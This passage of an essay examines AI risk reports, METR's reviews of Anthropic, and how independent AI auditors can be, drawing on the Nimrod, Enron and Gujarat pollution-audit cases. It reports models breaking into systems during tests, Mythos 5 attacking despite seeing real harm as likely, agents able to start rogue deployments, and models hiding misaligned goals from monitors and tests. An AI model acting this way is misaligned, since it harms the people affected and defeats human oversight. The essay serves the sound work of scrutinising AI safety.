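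These failures show that claim 5 needs evidence of the monitors' coverage as well as evidence that the model cannot hide. They do not refute the claim, because they happened in evaluations, and claim 5 is mostly about models that Anthropic's staff use for their work, where the monitoring is different.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose two lines of evidence support a claim, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The claim is in trouble only if both mislead. If they are independent, the remaining doubt is

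0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose both rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that both lines mislead if it is. Each line still has a 10% chance of misleading overall, so its own chance *q* of misleading when the assumption holds must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053

The chance that both mislead is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

The second line of evidence has reduced the doubt from 10% to 5.3% instead of to 1%. Adding more lines that share the assumption hardly helps. Four would still leave a doubt of just over 5%, about 500 times the 0.01% that four independent lines would leave. To reduce the doubt much further, the developer has to test the assumption or find evidence that does not depend on it.

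Claim 3 has four lines of support and lies somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic's evidence from earlier models and from its alignment tests depends heavily on claim 1, while an argument that the training process is unlikely to produce misalignment depends on it less.

When an argument needs every step to hold, the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. Anthropic's main argument for claim 5 has four such steps: a misaligned model would make many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors are running, staff would notice at least one, and the company would then prevent the harm. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would have only a 66% chance of holding. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, Anthropic would have to be about 97% sure of each step.

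Dependence also affects the formula for risk. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment has a 5% chance of existing, and safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm from a misbehaving model. Multiplying 5% by the remaining 10% gives a risk of 0.5%. But unknown misalignment has, by definition, already got past the company's checks. If safeguards would then stop only 20% of the harm, the risk is 5% times 80%, or 4%, which is eight times as high. Mowshowitz rejects claim 6 for this reason. Anthropic already concedes part of the point by writing "somewhat likely".

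### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman and colleagues rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in October 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was the main model under study. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

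Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution because it had become less certain of its arguments, not because it had concluded that one of its eight claims was false. It thought the arguments probably still supported "very low". The precaution was sensible because, when an estimated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the argument can be larger than the estimate itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about calculations of the danger from particle colliders in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

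The incidents gave Anthropic specific reasons for doubt. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the risk report, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so they were known misalignment, which is the subject of claim 2.

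In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) defended part of that claim, because the models had only tried to solve the exercises they were given. But a model without a secret goal can still be dangerous if it pursues an ordinary one despite the risk of real harm. In one experiment, when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway.

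Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk could never have been "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total cannot be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but also doubts that the three ratings have strict definitions. If they don't, no number of incidents could prove any of them wrong, and readers can learn more from the change of rating than from the rating itself.

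### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which had reduced the safety case to paperwork and box-ticking.

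AI developers could easily come to believe the same thing. One of Anthropic's four reasons for claim 3 is its experience with earlier models. That experience is evidence for the claim, but it gets weaker as new models differ more from old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson would have engineers look instead for ways the system could cause an accident.

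Claim 7 illustrates the danger. Anthropic chose eight routes to catastrophe and then explained why each is unlikely or manageable. Mowshowitz objects that addressing the threats a developer has listed itself provides little evidence about threats it has not thought of. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did mostly incidental damage while pursuing other goals, and a list built around intentional harm does not cover such damage well.

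### Making the argument easier to attack

Defenders of safety cases generally accept these dangers and try to counter them, for example by having a separate team attack the argument. In the 2025 pilot, an internal team at Anthropic and the evaluators at METR both reviewed the draft, with access to more evidence than the published version contains. Bowman and colleagues report that both teams endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. They also report that the drafting and reviews led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially and change how it trains models. METR also reviewed the August argument and agreed with the rating, though largely for its own reasons. Review can also fail. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, for approving the safety case without checking it properly.

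Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, requires the people who write a safety case to search for and record defeaters. For each defeater, they must find evidence that removes the doubt, change the claim, or keep the defeater as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. They must also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In the example of the 1,000 models, a misaligned model passes the better assessment 10% of the time and the worse one 80% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence if it comes from the better assessment but almost none if it comes from the worse one.

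Anthropic's four limitations are defeaters, though Anthropic doesn't use that term. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, Anthropic would have to list the doubt about covert capabilities beside claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 and state how much it reduces confidence in each.

It is difficult to state that confidence as a number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They found it hard to give credible probabilities for the individual claims, but trying to do so exposed weaknesses in the argument that its writers could then fix. They also proposed a way to prioritize defeaters, since no developer can investigate all of them.

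Even a rough number would make Anthropic's argument easier to check. If the company wrote that it was 95% sure of claim 1, a reader could work out that any conclusion resting entirely on that claim is at least 5% uncertain, and could ask whether "very low" is a fair description.

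## What can an external audit find out?

A reader can check whether Anthropic's claims, if true, would support its conclusion. Anthropic holds most of the records needed to check whether the claims are true, and it can show them to an outside auditor without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues want such an auditor to verify what a developer says about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

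### What a model test leaves out

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It worked mainly through the API, which lets outside programs send prompts to the model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

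Harder tasks would have given a better answer, but only about the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and a company's decision-making interact. A model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because a conclusion about one part may be wrong for the rest.

The medical chatbot has a rule that any mention of chest pain leads to advice to call an ambulance. A tester can send 1,000 messages about chest pain through the public app and count how many get that advice. An auditor can also find out whether the rule runs in the version the developer sells to clinics, who can switch it off, and whether anyone has. The auditor can look for the rule in the settings, check the logs to see whether it operates, and ask the engineers to explain any gaps between the two.

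An audit of this kind might have caught the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which did not run on contractors' conversations for about a year. Suppose the protected models handled 10 billion exchanges in that time and the classifiers screened 9.8 billion. If the exemptions on Anthropic's list accounted for 67 million of the difference, an auditor could ask about the other 133 million without knowing about the contractors' platforms. Because the classifiers' logging was off too, the auditor would have to get the total number of exchanges from another source, such as records of computing use.

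Preparing for an outsider can also turn up problems. Anthropic found the fourth of its models' break-ins while it was collecting transcripts for METR.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done.

| Level | Scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
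|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Limited non-public information | Much of what the company says | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well as its systems | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper than at AAL-2 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | No |
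| AAL-4 | The same full range | Deep enough to expose deliberate deception | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | No |

The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit can still uncover serious faults. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

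An auditor's access can include the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of decisions, and staff interviews. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues think similar terms would work for AI audits. For example, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a tight confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company cannot share directly, but the auditor would need some assurance that the summary was accurate.

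Audits cannot currently reach the top two levels, for both technical and organisational reasons. Confirming that a document is genuine is much easier than confirming that the company has withheld none. For example, to rule out deception, an auditor might have to establish that the company is not running an undisclosed model in some data centre. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research on such methods, and the leading companies to try them early.

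### Questions that changed a report

The 2025 pilot by Bowman and colleagues let METR look further into a company than a model test allows. The pilot concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which took from August to October, Anthropic provided the unredacted draft of the report, an internal team's criticism of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

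METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that the company knew of no further information that its researchers would consider essential.

The checklist led to a correction. Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake, which concerned how Anthropic had trained it.

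METR had less success checking whether the company's answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If a quarter of the relevant staff knew that one of the answers was false, interviewing one of them at random would have a 25% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have a 94% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and an employee who knew might not say so. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had grown between models.

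METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with some of the problems.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report, including five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was uncertain about one of the most important claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major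 incident, which any outsider could have observed.

One of METR's criticisms concerned the staff survey that was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited autonomy. In the final results, none of the 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Originally, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. The public system card included the original answers, but an auditor with access to staff could also ask the five why they changed them.

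An auditor can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, or find the argument too weak to settle the matter. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is an example of the second. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR, which had additional non-public material, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

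### Four companies in one month

Reviews of a developer's report start from the questions the developer chose to answer. METR set its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission.

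Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used them. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

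According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this broad access let METR put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessing a single model at its release, at least for misalignment. A model's release is a poor time to start examining internal use, because staff may have been working with the model for months.

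### Agreement for a different reason

In October 2026, METR returned to a much narrower review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and they call their review of its misalignment section "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

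The reason for a verdict affects how long it holds. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, each more capable successor needs a new assessment, however similar its training. If a strong safeguard makes it safe, the verdict may also apply to the next model, provided the safeguard still works. A reader who knows only that METR agreed with "low" can't tell which of these applies.

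Five days before that review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and had begun talks with others.

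Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two documents from what it calls a high-access assessment. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research by then. Both findings can be true because the threshold is supposed to be reached before the risk becomes high.

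The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Even with deep access, METR could not settle the question. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

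### Who controlled what the public could read

The companies had different rights over METR's text in each case:

| Assessment | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review the text before publication, on the informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | METR made one minor point less revealing |
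| May 2026, four companies | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently before approving any of it, but not veto the report | METR left out some supporting details |
| October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the whole review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

Companies could leave the pilot silently in May, so readers could not tell from the report whether another company had joined and then withdrawn. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

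In November, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is considerably better than silent deletion because readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence shows. For the October review, readers could see everything METR wrote, but METR had seen much less evidence than in November.

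These assessments cannot show whether more access makes an auditor more or less worried, because they concern different risks, models and months. A fair test would require two teams to review the same report at the same time, one with only the text and the other also with access to records and staff.

The March review comes a little closer to such a test, because METR marked where private answers from Anthropic had changed its mind about the same report. METR dropped three objections and downgraded another from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Most of the answers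 were reassuring, but Anthropic wrote them, so METR's agreement was only as reliable as the answers were accurate.

### Should outsiders verify claims or produce evidence?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from the company's own claims. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is premature for loss of control, the possibility that AI systems undermine human control or seize it entirely.

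To verify a claim, an auditor needs to know what would make it false. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are far too general to check this way, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its procedures without learning whether they work.

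Cotra would therefore have outsiders work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them in several ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they cannot easily discuss in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Anyone could judge how well the investigators had done their job, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

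METR's March review supports part of this argument. METR complained that Anthropic never said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a criterion, Anthropic could say that almost any test result was consistent with its claim, and an auditor could not show otherwise.

But developers also make claims that are precise enough to check. For example, an auditor could have shown that Anthropic's count of the users exempt from its classifiers was false. Cotra is mainly concerned with what a model might do, but these claims are about what a company has done, and checking whether a safeguard is switched on does not require a mature science of AI risk.

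An auditor can also make a vague claim more precise by asking about it. The claim that "the risk is low" is hard to refute, but in 2025 METR used a checklist to break the case for it into assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or deny, and one of the answers turned out to be doubtful. That exercise concerned the same kind of risk as Cotra's argument. Vague claims from companies are therefore a reason to demand more precise ones as well as to look elsewhere for evidence.

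Scientists follow the questions that look most promising, and may never check something dull, such as whether contractors' conversations pass through a filter. An auditor with a fixed list of things to verify has to check every item or report that they did not. A published experiment on one model in September also gives little assurance that a safeguard is still running in December. An auditor can repeat the same checks the next year, or at another company, and after a new release or a serious incident, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

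But a list contains only the questions its writers thought of. None of the companies had to answer the question behind the four-company report in a claim of its own, and METR had to assemble the evidence itself. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this point. They want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge, rather than just confirm the tests a company has picked. Such an audit would include much of what Cotra calls science.

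Brundage and colleagues disagree more sharply with Cotra about secrecy. They think many details are legitimately confidential, and that the public can rely on an expert who has seen them, as it does with company accounts. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and notes that METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code. But Cotra wants readers to have to trust only investigators' honesty, not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

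The November assessment fell well short of that aim. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, while Anthropic wants to avoid helping them build stronger models faster. Both aims are reasonable, but they may conflict when the question is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the same evidence could do both. Where a company cannot safely publish that evidence, a second auditor could examine it and publish a separate judgement. Readers would still rely on experts, but they would know whether two of them agreed on what the evidence showed.

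## Who is independent enough to audit an AI developer?

If two auditors both depend on the developer they audit, one's agreement adds little to the other's findings. An honest, competent outside auditor can still be biased towards the company, and readers of the audit report usually cannot detect the bias.

### How an auditor loses independence

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer pays a firm $200,000 a year for an audit, and one year the firm finds that no doctor has reviewed patients' complaints for months. If the firm reports this, it expects to lose the client and five years of fees, or $1 million. If it keeps quiet, the omission has perhaps a 5% chance of being discovered and costing the firm $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of keeping quiet is $500,000, half the cost of reporting. Few auditors would calculate so coldly, but lenient auditors will tend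 to keep their clients.

An auditor may lack independence even if the developer pays it nothing. The developer can still choose an auditor it expects to be friendly, or set a scope that avoids weak spots, for example by asking only whether a complaints policy exists. It may also have the right to redact the report. People move between auditors and developers, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later has a reason to be lenient. Desai adds the case of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design.

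### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

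Anthropic began the arrangement with METR in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

This helps solve the problem of scope, since evaluators who can look around depend less on the questions the company chose. They can also put questions to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to talk to can get nothing done. In its 2025 review, METR conducted only one staff interview.

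But Chiodo also thinks that evaluators who have a badge and a desk, and go to the Friday drinks, will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The two objections conflict, because the contact that lets evaluators learn what is going on also makes them less independent. Rotating the team would help, though it would lose people who know the company. A waiting period before an evaluator could take a job there would also help. Since 2004, US law has generally made senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

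The other dispute is over redaction. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Amodei promised that the company would not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

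I think most security engineers would say Chiodo goes too far, because publishing a working way around a bioweapon filter would help only attackers.

METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. In October 2025, it judged Anthropic's redactions to a public report justified on balance (METR, 2025). The redaction categories can still cover a great deal, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment showed.

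### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay is a polemic, but its main objections are specific enough to weigh one by one.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Readers can discount METR's findings because of these ties, but they can't work out from the disclosure how much to discount them.

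Money is a less clear case. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. In August, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, so losing a single $10 million grant would be unlikely to shut METR down. Free access is harder to replace, because METR cannot evaluate frontier models without using them.

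Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Auditors are always outnumbered, and a small team can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample. But Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and six people cannot provide that.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's researchers are protected mainly by how bad it would look to expel them, which deters a dramatic expulsion more than a gradual loss of access.

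Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with evaluators other than METR and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Having more evaluators makes it harder for one friendship to decide the outcome, but Anthropic still picks all of them. The best evidence of METR's independence is its published work, such as the harsh review of Anthropic's August risk report by Jurkovic and colleagues, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written.

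### What happened when New York required audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which makes bias audits compulsory for certain software used to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results online. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds a large disparity.

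Under the city's rules, an auditor is independent only if it has not helped to use, develop or distribute the software and does not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The company being checked still chooses and pays the auditor.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. They found 18 reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

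Enforcement was also weak. Hardly anyone checked whether the audits existed, so the rule about who may audit did little good. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

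### Who audits the auditors?

Financial auditing also had a definition of independence, and it failed at Enron. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the case as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, but that threat hadn't been enough to make Andersen careful.

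In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. In 2024 they found serious deficiencies in about 39% of the audits they reviewed. They select many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Readers could not have learned of these deficiencies from the signed opinions.

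In the chatbot example, suppose an overseer reopened one audit in five and always found the missing complaint reviews. The chance of exposure would rise from 5% to 24%, and the expected cost of silence would rise from $500,000 to $2.4 million, making silence more expensive than honesty.

An overseer also needs to keep its inspection plans secret from the firms it inspects. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and paid a $50 million penalty for this in 2019. An AI developer that learned which logs an evaluator would sample could similarly prepare for the evaluation.

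### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

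*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

It originally had no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" for the board committees to meet by the same day. Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor is to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline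 for finishing their work.

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is easy to confirm. One company could invite a hostile team with free access to its staff while another hired the consultancy that designed its controls, and both would have met the accord's audit commitment. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public may never learn the auditor's findings.

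### State laws and federal proposals

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 and sets rules for auditors' access, record retention and publication. A developer that dislikes its auditor may still look for a more lenient one, but it cannot forgo the audit.

Other states have started by addressing who can work as an auditor. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of these laws, reports that California will create a registry and bar anyone not on it from offering AI audits, while a state agency convenes working groups on standards. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing.

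In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering auditing and embedded evaluators. A legal duty would answer Gyges's objection about expulsion, as long as the company could not dismiss the particular team. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Elon Musk wants rival developers to test each other's models. Rivals have little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate faults or use the tests to learn each other's secrets.

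### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation or registration | Excludes unqualified auditors and those with obvious conflicts | The developer still chooses and pays |
| An overseer of auditors | Makes a lenient audit riskier for the auditor | The overseer needs access, skill and its own safeguards |
| Pooled payment | Developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | A developer that chooses its auditor can still reward leniency with more work |
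| Assigned auditors | An outside body makes the choice | There must be enough qualified auditors to assign |
| Government inspection | Inspectors can have legal powers, and the company can't dismiss them | Budgets and political pressure |

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested several of these together in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely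 that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The experiment also depended on a quantity that someone else could remeasure. An overseer could recheck whether a classifier covers contractors' conversations and penalise an auditor who got it wrong. It would struggle to verify or penalise an auditor's judgement that the risk of misalignment is "low", since two careful teams might disagree about that without either being biased.

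Random assignment would also be difficult while so few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Pooled payment and repeat checks need fewer auditors, so they could start sooner. Government inspectors would be the hardest for a company to remove, but New York's experience is a reason not to rely on them alone. The city department had the legal power to enforce and still missed most of what the comptroller's auditors found.

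An auditor's independence also doesn't by itself make a company fix faults. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including mandatory repairs and a way to tell outsiders when a system fails a check.

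## Can any evidence support a claim of absolute safety?

An independent auditor with full access could confirm that doctors review complaints about the medical chatbot and that its chest-pain rule runs everywhere, but not that the chatbot will never hurt anyone. The usual arguments for this limit come from the definition of safety, logic, statistics and the theory of computation, and some of them rule out less than people think.

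### What the word promises

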